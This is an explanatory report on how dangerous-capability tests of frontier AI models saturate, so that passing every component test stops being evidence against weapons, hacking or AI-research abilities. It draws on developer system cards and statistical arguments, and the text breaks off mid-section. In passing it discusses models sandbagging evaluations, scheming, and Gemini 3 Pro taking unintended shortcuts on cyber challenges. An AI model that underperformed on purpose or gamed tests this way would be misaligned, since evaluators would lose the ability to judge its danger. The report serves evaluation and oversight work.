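# Ceiling effects in dangerous-capability tests: when passing every component test stops being evidence

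## Capability thresholds and the two kinds of test

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities, usually before they release it. The tests cover a few severe harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and the automation of AI research, which could bring on the other dangers sooner. A ceiling effect occurs when a test has become so easy for those taking it that scores bunch near the top and no longer separate good performers from far better ones. This matters more in dangerous-capability tests than in ordinary benchmarks, because developers use low scores on these tests as evidence that a model is safe to release without extra protection.

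### What a threshold triggers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most contain such thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal threshold as an if-then rule in which safeguards must reach a matching level if a measured sign of danger reaches a set level.

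Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sets a biology threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. At that level, the company commits to blocking dangerous exchanges with filters, controlling which trusted users may bypass them, continually trying to break its own defences, and protecting the model from theft.

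For cyber, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development, though nobody had yet shown that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first for any OpenAI model, and disclosed delays to parts of Astra's development and release. The wording of these levels may change, since Constantin's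 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in mid-August that a revision was under way.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its highest threshold for automating AI research at a model that can do all the work of any Google research team devoted to improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. Google recommends that the whole industry guard such a model with exceptional security, even if this substantially hinders innovation.

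Safeguards at these levels cost money, slow releases and annoy legitimate users, so a developer needs to know which level a model has reached. At Google, a finding that a model reaches none of the thresholds permits further development and release, because the company deems the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised, in the original version of its policy, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear.

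The thresholds above describe what a person could do with a model, not a score it must reach. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often rest on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone therefore has to choose tests for each threshold and judge from the results whether the model has crossed it.

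That verdict appears in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) runs to more than 200 pages. It covers general abilities, resistance to misuse, honesty and signs of misaligned behaviour, and ends with the tests that the company's safety policy requires for weapons, hacking and autonomous research. It also describes how the company reached its decision. Specialist teams wrote up the evidence, a separate internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the final call. A developer makes an inability claim when it states in a system card that a model has not reached a threshold.

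### Parts and wholes

Two kinds of test can support a claim that a model can't do something. To illustrate the difference with a harmless example, suppose we want to know whether a model can guide a beginner through building a small wooden sailing boat.

A component test covers one skill or step. One question shows a drawing of the hull and asks for the length of a plank. Another shows a photograph of a glue joint and asks why it failed. Others ask how much weight the finished boat can carry, or which of four timbers resists rot. Each question has a right answer, takes minutes and needs no workshop. A component battery is a set of these questions run together on one model.

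An end-to-end test covers the whole job. The tester gives a beginner a shed, a budget and access to the model, and checks after three months whether the beginner has built a boat that floats. This measures skills that the battery leaves out, such as choosing what to do next, noticing in week nine that a frame from week two is crooked, and improvising when the timber does not match the plan. To learn how much the model contributed, the tester needs an uplift trial, which compares beginners who have the model with beginners who work without it.

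Testers can't have people build real weapons, so they use a safe substitute. In the boat example, this would be a complete written building plan, marked by a shipwright. The shipwright would look mainly for critical failures, which are errors that would each sink the boat however good the rest of the plan was. Anthropic ran a similar test in biology. It asked participants with doctoral-level expertise, some using the model and some not, to write a full laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and counted critical failures out of a possible eighteen.

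Developers' labels do not always follow this distinction. Anthropic describes some automated computational biology exercises as end-to-end because the model must finish a whole analysis, but that analysis is only one of many steps in a weapons project. The distinction depends on how much of the harmful project a test covers, and some tests fall in between, such as long chains of design and protocol tasks that a model must complete without failing any.

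### Why batteries came first

The most obvious reason is that uplift trials take a lot of time and money. For one trial in creative biology, Anthropic recruited twenty molecular biologists with PhDs, gave them up to twenty hours each over three days, and paid several experts to grade the reports. It ran its automated biology tests on several versions of Claude Opus 4.6, including the final one. The uplift trials took too long to do the same, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version and relied on the automated scores to show that the earlier and final versions were comparable.

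OpenAI said in 2025 that it could now develop and release better models more often than before, and needed tests that kept up. Its framework therefore requires every covered model to go through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests that approximate a threshold. OpenAI uses slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and expert attempts to draw out dangerous help, to check the automated results or settle a doubtful case.

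Automatic scoring suits hacking especially well. The standard component test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the test-taker must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The string is either right or wrong. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out that testers can build such puzzles for many skills and levels of difficulty, whereas experiments with human participants are expensive and hard to design well. For example, volunteers may not be as persistent as real attackers.

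Small tests are also less hazardous to run. A complete and correct plan for a weapon is dangerous regardless of who wrote it or why, while an answer to one question about laboratory technique reveals much less. Testers can reduce the hazard further by asking about harmless organisms instead of dangerous ones, as one battery in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card does with questions about unusual engineering. Such questions are less closely tied to the threat. Anthropic calls them weak proxies and admits that it does not know what the passing score should be.

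### From a failed test to a claim of inability

Goemans and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI or the UK's AI Safety Institute, set out the reasoning behind such claims in 2024. They wrote it as a template for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, of the kind that nuclear operators and railways already use. Their subject was cyberattack, and their aim was to make explicit an argument that developers were already relying on without spelling it out. With their example filled in, the chain has six links:

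1. **A threat model.** A technically minded non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and does so as well as a trained beginner in the field, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The template starts from the easiest harmful scenarios on purpose, since a model that cannot enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.
2. **The skills the threat requires.** The attacker must discover a vulnerability and must then exploit it.
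3. **Tests of those skills.** Each skill gets its own suite of capture-the-flag puzzles.
4. **A bar.** Experiments or expert estimates establish how a non-expert and an apprentice would score with nothing but internet search.
5. **A failed test.** The model, after a serious effort to get its best performance, scores no higher than the apprentice.
6. **The conclusion.** The model cannot raise the non-expert to apprentice level, so this threat is not a reason to withhold it.

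The developer repeats the exercise for the other threat models and other areas of risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a shorter version of the same argument, as a list of red lines with evidence that the system crosses none of them. The chain does not cover new kinds of attack, because no one can write tests for them in advance. For those, Goemans and colleagues rely instead on monitoring after release and a promise to revise the case.

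The argument depends on the step from the fifth link to the sixth. If the attack requires both skills, a model that lacks either one cannot carry it out, so failure on one suite is enough to rule out the attack. Goemans and colleagues set this standard when they call the tests adequate only if failure on either suite means the threat model is not a concern. But they also define their test tasks more loosely, as tasks on which performance correlates with the wider ability. Such tasks need not be prerequisites, so a model might do badly on the puzzles and still carry out the attack by a route the puzzles do not cover.

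The template has a place for such objections, called defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on. Skills might interact, so that scores on separate test suites misrepresent what a model can do when it combines them. The most persistent worry is about elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated tries and computing budget. A tester who does this poorly will record failures on tasks that a determined attacker could get the model to do. A state with a private collection of software flaws could train the model further on material no evaluator has. For similar reasons, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model might also underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues regarded this as hypothetical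 in 2024.

Their main remedy for weak elicitation is to set the bar well below the point of real danger, so that a modest improvement by an attacker does not overturn the result. This is sensible, but models making ordinary progress will pass a lower bar sooner, possibly while they are still far from posing the threat.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model past the capability threshold should pass a rule-out test, so failing one is evidence that the model is below the threshold. Most of the company's tests are rule-out tests. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, so it requires a higher score, reached reliably, on tasks whose completion would itself be worrying. Passing a rule-in test is not decisive, because the chief executive and the safety officer weigh all the evidence.

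A single test can have both bars. For a pair of long virology exercises relevant to its lower biology threshold, Anthropic treats a score under 50 percent as ruling the ability out and a score over 80 percent as a sign that the model has it. A score in between supports neither conclusion, so more testing is needed.

Developers use the word "threshold" for both a rule-out bar, which is a score on one test, and a capability threshold, which is a level of danger in the world, so the two are easy to confuse. A model can pass the rule-out bar on a dozen tests and still be short of the capability threshold. Anthropic states that passing a rule-out test does not show that a model has the ability, only that the test can no longer help to rule it out. For example, one short test can establish that someone cannot read drawings and so will not build a boat from them, but a perfect score could come from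 a shipwright or from someone who has never held a saw.

A battery of component tests supports a firm conclusion only while models fail some of the tests. Once a model passes them all, its scores are consistent with a capability just short of the threshold or far beyond it. Any claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability must then rest on end-to-end tests and expert judgment, which are slow and expensive, and which developers could use sparingly while the component tests were still informative.

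## Why a top score cannot show how far past a threshold a model is

A test result favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely it is, and equals the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. Forensic experts use this ratio to tell a court how strong their evidence is, and *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) sets out the rule for applying it. The judge or jury multiplies their starting odds by the expert's ratio to get the new odds.

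Suppose a developer's staff think, before testing, that a new model has a 30 percent chance of being past a capability threshold, or odds of 3 to 7. They run a demanding rule-out test that 10 percent of models past the threshold and 80 percent of models below it would fail. If the model fails, the likelihood ratio is 10/80, or one eighth, so the odds drop to 3 to 56, a chance of about 5 percent.

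A year later the staff test a stronger model, again starting from a 30 percent chance that it is past the threshold. By now 99 percent of models past the threshold pass the test, and so do 95 percent of those below it. The new model passes too. The ratio is 99/95, or 1.04, so the chance rises only to about 31 percent. The test and the threshold haven't changed, but the models below the threshold have improved. Most of them used to lack some component skill, and now most of them have every skill the test covers.

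A failure in that second year would still cut the chance to about 8 percent. But only about 4 models in 100 would fail, and the staff would have good reason to distrust a failure, because a strong model that fails an easy test may be sandbagging or may have been poorly elicited.

The starting figure of 30 percent is a judgment, and people will disagree about it. A pass in the second year does little to settle the disagreement, because it moves someone who began at 5 percent only to 5.2, and someone who began at 60 only to 61. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help much either. Ten such passes would raise 30 percent to about 39 if the results were independent, but results from one battery rarely are. A model that has passed nine of the tests will almost certainly pass the tenth, so the tenth pass adds almost no evidence.

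*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to red teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur counts evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. Suppose a procedure would draw harmful output from an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and from a safe one 10 percent of the time. If it fails to do so, that result provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. A procedure that succeeds 90 percent of the time against both kinds of model provides no evidence. On this scale, the failure in the first year above carries 3 bits, and the pass in the second year carries 0.06.

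Kaur also shows that relabelling or combining results cannot raise the maximum evidence a procedure can yield. A developer therefore can't get more evidence from a passed battery by rescoring the same passes and failures. The developer needs new observations, from harder tasks or perhaps from transcripts of how the model reached its answers.

The pass rates in the example are invented, and real ones are hard to get because nobody has a collection of models known to be past a bioweapons threshold. One team tried to weigh real evidence in this way while reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the exercise helped by making the team examine the evidence in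 a structured way, but that its outputs were not directly useful. The same seems roughly true of dangerous-capability tests. The ratio won't give a trustworthy probability, but it does show which results could change someone's assessment of a model.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The arithmetic so far treats every model past the threshold the same, however far past it is. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, can distinguish these models because it places test takers and questions on a single scale. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the answers of 192 language models. Anthropic uses the theory to build an index of its own models' capability.

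In the common two-parameter version, each model has an ability and each question has two properties. A question's difficulty, written b, is the ability at which a test taker has an even chance of getting it right. Its discrimination, written a, is how sharply that chance rises around the difficulty. The probability P of a correct answer is then:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

This is an S-shaped curve. It is near zero for test takers far below the difficulty, one half for those at the difficulty, and near one for those far above it. The scale has no natural unit, so analysts usually set zero at the average of some reference group and use the group's standard deviation as the unit. An ability of 3 then means three standard deviations above that average.

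The theory also gives the amount that one question reveals about a test taker's ability:

information = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, where it equals one quarter, and it shrinks towards zero as P approaches one. An answer therefore gives the most information when it is hardest to predict, and a question the model is certain to get right gives none. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate (the typical size of its error) is one divided by the square root of the total.

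The best questions for measuring a model therefore change as the model improves, but a fixed test keeps the same questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) showed this change in a simulated training run on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. As the simulated ability rose over fifty steps, the most informative questions went from very easy to very difficult.

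### A test of forty questions

Take a component test of 40 questions, all with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0. The formulas give these results for models of different ability:

| Ability | Chance of passing one question | Average score out of 40 | Standard error of the ability estimate | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20.0 | 0.21 | about one in a trillion |
| 1 | 82% | 32.7 | 0.27 | 0.03% |
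| 2 | 95% | 38.1 | 0.50 | 14% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 39.6 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 4 | 99.75% | 39.9 | 2.1 | 91% |
| 5 | 99.94% | 39.98 | 4.5 | 98% |

The test measures a model at ability 0 to within about a fifth of a unit. At ability 3 the error is five times larger, and at ability 5 it is 4.5 units, nearly as large as the whole range in the table.

Now suppose a model gets all 40 right. A model at ability 1 would do this about three times in ten thousand, and a model at ability 3 would do it 64 percent of the time. The perfect score therefore favours ability 3 over ability 1 by about 2,000 to 1, which is strong evidence that the model is not weak. But a model at ability 5 would get a perfect score 98 percent of the time, so the score favours ability 5 over ability 3 by only about 1.5 to 1. Even a model of unlimited ability can't do better than score 40 every time, so a perfect score can never favour any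 higher ability over ability 3 by more than 1.6 to 1.

A perfect score thus sets a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. In *The Bit Scale*, Wallmark and Wiberg (2025) likewise interpret the maximum score on their scale as meaning that the test taker is at or above the top of what the test can measure. A perfect score doesn't even give a best estimate of ability, because the probability of getting one keeps rising with ability and never peaks.

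Analysts who need an ability estimate from a top score get one by adding an assumption. Chapman (2022), in *Expected a posteriori scoring in PROMIS®*, describes the problem for a set of health questionnaires. A patient who answers "never" to a question about feeling totally drained might be slightly tired or unusually energetic. If the analyst cuts the scale off at 4, the most likely score for that answer is 4, and with a cut-off of 6, it is 6. The usual remedy is to assume beforehand how ability is spread across the population and combine that assumption with the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do this for language models, assuming a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

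On the 40-question test, that method puts a model with a perfect score at ability 2.2. With a bell curve twice as wide, the same answers put it at 2.9, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed curve. The method is reasonable for an ordinary member of the reference group, but a new frontier model is interesting mainly because it may be nothing like earlier models.

Adding questions of the same difficulty would barely help. A model at ability 5 misses about one of them in 1,800, so it would take roughly 18,000 questions to measure it as precisely as 40 measure a model at ability 0. Harder questions would work much better. If the 40 questions had difficulty 4 instead of 0, a model at ability 3 would average about 7 correct answers and a model at ability 5 about 33, so one sitting would separate them easily. The harder test could not separate weak models, though, because a model at ability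 0 would almost always score zero, and so would one far below it. Hard questions are also expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, assume in their economic model that the cost rises ever faster with difficulty, because fewer experts can write such questions and check the answers.

Real tests show the same loss of precision near the top. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* reports a standard error of about 0.5 for people two standard deviations above the mean, against 0.3 for people one standard deviation below it, even though the test's designers deliberately kept questions that measured high ability. For language models, *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) calculated how much information each question gave at five points across the range of model ability. A large share gave almost none, and the problem was worst for the weakest and strongest models. Part of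 this effect comes from treating estimated question difficulties as exact, and averaging over the uncertainty removes much of it.

METR's time-horizon estimates for AI agents are a more familiar example. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR fits the same S-shaped curve, with task length in place of difficulty. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, the estimate was "at least 16 hours", and The Decoder reported an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In May, METR warned in a notice on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November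 update addressed this by adding tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### What the floor is a floor on

A perfect score establishes a minimum only for the ability that the questions measure. Item response theory in its simple form assumes that every answer depends on a single ability, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this never holds exactly in practice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying factor explained 47 percent of the variation between models across eight benchmarks of how safely models behave, and three factors explained 77 percent. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) drops the assumption that better models are better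 at everything and adds a term for how well each question suits each model.

A model that passes every component test may still lack the skills that only an end-to-end test measures. A developer can therefore claim without contradiction that the model is below the dangerous-capability threshold, but the component results don't support that conclusion.

The minimum also depends on the questions being new to the model. If they appeared in its training data, it may have memorised the answers, so even a perfect score shows little. Esposito and Zhang account for this by reducing the value of each question according to how exposed it is.

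### Small differences across many steps

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a long project much more often than one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If a project has 20 steps and all of them must succeed, the 95 percent model will finish 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 percent, of its attempts, while the 99 percent model will finish 82 percent.

On a 40-question test of similar steps, these two models would average 38 and 39.6. Chance alone moves the first model's score by about 1.4 questions from one run to the next, so a single run might well fail to distinguish them. The two reliabilities correspond roughly to abilities 2 and 3 in the table above.

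Differences further up the scale can matter just as much, but the battery does not detect them. Suppose 19 of the 20 steps are as easy as the questions on the test and one has difficulty 4. A model at ability 3 gets that step right 18 percent of the time, so it finishes the project in about 15 percent of attempts. A model at ability 5 finishes in about 81 percent. Both would score at least 39 out of 40 on the battery nearly every time.

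All of these figures assume that the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one step doesn't change the probability of success at the others. Real steps break this assumption in several ways, some of which make the figures too high and others too low.

Failures may come from fixed gaps in a model's skill rather than bad luck. METR found that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 50 percent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, but it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A project made only of tasks the agent always completes would succeed every time, but adding a single task it always fails would make the whole project fail every time. In the extreme case where 20 steps all succeed or fail together, the two models above finish 95 and 99 percent of their attempts, so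 the large gap between them shrinks to 4 percentage points.

Errors can also carry forward. In the boat example, a crooked frame in week two makes the work of week nine harder, which lowers the chance of finishing below the product of the per-step chances. But a model that checks its work can recover. If it notices every failure and gets one fresh try, a 95 percent chance per step becomes 99.75 percent, and a 20-step project succeeds 95 percent of the time. Noticing mistakes therefore matters a lot in long projects, and questions with one graded answer hardly test it.

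The 36 and 82 percent figures are therefore illustrations and shouldn't be used as forecasts for any real project. Without the independence assumption, we can conclude only that scores near the top of a component test are compatible with very different chances of completing the whole project. Finding the correct chance requires either a model of how the steps depend on each other or a test of the whole project.

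### Past its bar and at its ceiling

Developers call a test "saturated" under two conditions, which have different consequences. A test is past its bar when models score above the rule-out bar but can still score higher. It is at its ceiling when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them.

Suppose the developer sets the rule-out bar on the 40-question test at 20 correct answers, because a trained beginner would score about that. Models at abilities 1 and 2 average 33 and 38, so neither result supports an inability claim, but the developer can still see that the second model is stronger. The first model's headroom, the gap between its score and the maximum, is about 7 questions. By ability 3 the headroom is less than half a question, so further improvement barely changes the score.

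A test can still be useful after a model passes its threshold. If one release scores 24 and the next scores 36, the developer learns that something large changed and that it should examine the new model more closely. The developer loses this warning once scores reach the maximum. Automated tests can also be used to check that two versions of a model are comparable, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. That check stops working when both versions get perfect scores, because they will look comparable however much their capabilities differ.

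Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation more strictly, in a way that matches the second condition. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first part holds, they call it stagnated, because the models may be stuck for some other reason and a better one could still score higher. They found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks, none of them chosen for testing dangerous abilities.

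The count of saturated benchmarks is less precise than the definition of saturation. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance would produce, so a tight cluster of mediocre scores can also register as saturation. Using the top three models instead of the top five barely changed the ranking of benchmarks, but fewer than half kept the same saturation grade.

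The ceiling can also be well below 100 percent, for example because of faulty questions. If 2 of the 40 questions have wrong answer keys, a flawless model scores 38, and readers will wrongly think it had room to score higher. A score of 39 on the 40-question test gives a best-fit ability of 2.4, so one bad key is enough to make an enormously capable model look moderately strong. Item response theory offers some help in finding bad keys. Hofmann and colleagues found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong labels, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses fitted models to search for mislabeled questions.

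Another cause is scoring by the best of many attempts. OpenAI counts a capture-the-flag exercise as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 tries, and it allows 16 tries for its simulated network attacks. This makes sense because an attacker can also try repeatedly and needs only one success, but it makes the top score much easier to reach. If tries are independent, a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time on a single try will succeed at least once in 12 tries almost 99 percent of the time. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time gets practically the same score, although it is far more useful to an attacker who must avoid being noticed. Because tries on the same task often fail for the same reason, the real effect is probably smaller than this calculation suggests.

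### How easy tests hid a gap in hacking ability

In spring 2026 people argued about whether Claude Mythos Preview was the leap in hacking ability that Anthropic had described. Anthropic gave early access to organisations that would use the model to fix their software. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June and found, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that the apparent tie had two causes.

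Mythos Preview first looked close to GPT-5.5 partly because some comparisons used an early snapshot, which really was close, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the benchmarks first used for the comparison were also close to their ceilings. Mythos Preview had essentially reached the top of Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and CyberGym, which asks a model to trigger 1,507 known software flaws. Epoch AI judged that about 5 percent of CyberGym's tasks had descriptions too vague for them to be solved reliably, and suspected that the highest achievable score was even lower than that implies.

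The gap became visible on newer tests with higher ceilings. ExploitBench gives a model 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and awards credit for each of 16 levels of control the model gains, so it can distinguish between two models that both fall short of a complete attack. ExploitGym requires a complete attack on each of 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs. Its creators estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of these flaws can be fully exploited, so Epoch AI treated 65 percent as the maximum score. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, which placed Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 about 2 to 3 months ahead.

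The size of the gap is uncertain because the 90 percent intervals overlap, running from 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Still, Epoch AI was confident that Mythos Preview was much better at turning a known flaw into a working attack, and Anthropic's own tests suggested the same.

Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI could not find a benchmark for it that earlier models had not already mastered. It relied on indirect signs instead. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in public was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to find flaws, which could have produced a surge by itself. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos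 Preview. Without a harder benchmark, Epoch AI could not say how much of the surge came from a better model and how much from more people looking.

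## How often frontier assessments ran out of informative component tests

Developers publish their models' scores on component tests, so anyone can count how often a model has scored too high for those tests to be informative. The count here covers four releases: Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro (both November 2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). It relies on the companies' own assessments in Anthropic's system cards for its two models, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

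These four releases are a sample of the many models the three companies released between April 2025 and November 2026, and the rate across all of them could be higher or lower. The two Claude models also aren't independent cases, because they came out three months apart and took many of the same tests.

Other developers disclosed much less, at least in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and none for R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The institute's wider safety index that summer covered seven companies, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, and credited only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with substantive testing for large-scale dangers.

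### How to repeat the count

Each release gets one entry for each of three risk areas: biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI research. Each entry starts with the capability threshold that the developer still had to rule out. For example, OpenAI already treats its models as High in biology, so the threshold left to rule out for GPT-6 Astra is Critical.

The next step is to compare the model's scores on the component tests for that threshold with the bars the developer set. If the model stays below the bar on most of the tests, they count as informative. Otherwise, they count as "past the bar" if most scores leave headroom and "at the ceiling" if most do not. If the tests are split, the entry is mixed. Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold, so only the remaining headroom matters for its cyber tests.

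The developers' own word "saturated" doesn't settle an entry, because they apply it to scores as far apart as 66 and 100 percent.

| Release | Area | Component tests | What the conclusion rested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Biology | Mixed | An expert trial, in which the plans still had critical failures |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Cyber | Not coded | The release decision drew no cyber conclusion |
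| Claude Opus 4.5 | AI research | Past the bar, barely | A staff survey and impressions from long tasks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Biology | Informative, after a change of method | Expert red teaming, open-ended questions and outside tests |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber | At the ceiling | Failure on harder end-to-end challenges |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AI research | Informative | The component tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Biology | Past the bar | Expert trials and red teaming |
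| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cyber | At the ceiling, except CyberGym | No threshold to rule out |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research | Past the bar | A staff survey |
| GPT-6 Astra | Biology | Informative | The component tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | Mixed | Threshold reached, on component tests and expert-run attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | AI research | Informative | The component tests |

In five of the eleven coded entries, the component tests were no longer informative because the model had passed the bar (three entries) or reached the ceiling (two). Two entries were mixed, and in the other four the tests were still informative.

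Nine of the eleven entries involve an inability claim. The other two are cyber entries. Anthropic had no cyber threshold to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold. Only three of the nine claims, one by Google and two by OpenAI, rested mainly on component tests. All four of Anthropic's claims rested on trials, outside experts or staff opinion.

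A few entries are judgment calls. A stricter reader might move Gemini 3 Pro's biology entry to mixed, and a looser one might put GPT-6 Astra's cyber entry at the ceiling.

### Cyber scores near the maximum

The ceiling in the strict sense appears only in cyber. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, on CyberGym and on its own set of hacking puzzles, and concluded that the model had saturated them all. The model scored about 100 percent on Cybench. It solved 45 of 49 of Anthropic's own puzzles: every web, reverse-engineering and network puzzle, 16 of 18 in cryptography, and 5 of 7 that required taking control of insecure software on a remote server. (Anyone who checks these figures will find that Anthropic's descriptions of the five categories add up to 58 puzzles, not 49.)

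Anthropic regards the network puzzles as a key indicator of catastrophic risk because they require an attacker to explore several connected machines and break into them in stages. The model solved all five puzzles, so they could not measure any further improvement.

The model scored 66 percent on CyberGym, which Anthropic also called saturated. Part of the gap between 66 and 100 arises because the CyberGym figure is based on a single try per task, while in the Cybench figure a puzzle is counted as solved if any of 30 tries succeeds.

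CyberGym also had room left to register progress in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote that its benchmarks could no longer do so. Anthropic was right about Cybench but premature about CyberGym. When Epoch AI reviewed the benchmarks that June, it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had essentially reached the top of CyberGym.

Anthropic could no longer use its existing puzzles to measure how much stronger the next model would be at hacking. This did not invalidate an inability claim, because its policy sets no level of hacking ability that a model must stay under. Its staff had already seen Claude Opus 4.6 do things that the tests did not capture, including some they had expected only from later models. The model still failed many of the hardest tasks they gave it, so its abilities had limits, but the existing puzzles were no longer hard enough to show them.

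Google set an alert threshold below its cyber capability threshold to give warning before a model could cross the capability threshold between two assessments. The test for the alert threshold has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and each covers one bottleneck skill, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11.

On two of those 11, Gemini 3 Pro had found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, and counted them as solved. Google gave a model between 10 and 200 tries at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one try succeeded.

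With one hard challenge left unsolved, the set could provide almost no evidence about a stronger successor. Google had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google based its inability claim on that result, which it called preliminary. Google retired its other cyber tests because they provided little information beyond the 50 challenges.

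### A harder benchmark that lasted a few months

OpenAI's cyber results show how quickly replacement tests can stop being informative. For GPT-6 Astra, the company retired both tests it had used for the High level (an internal set of capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench) because models had saturated them. It adopted six others, four public and two internal.

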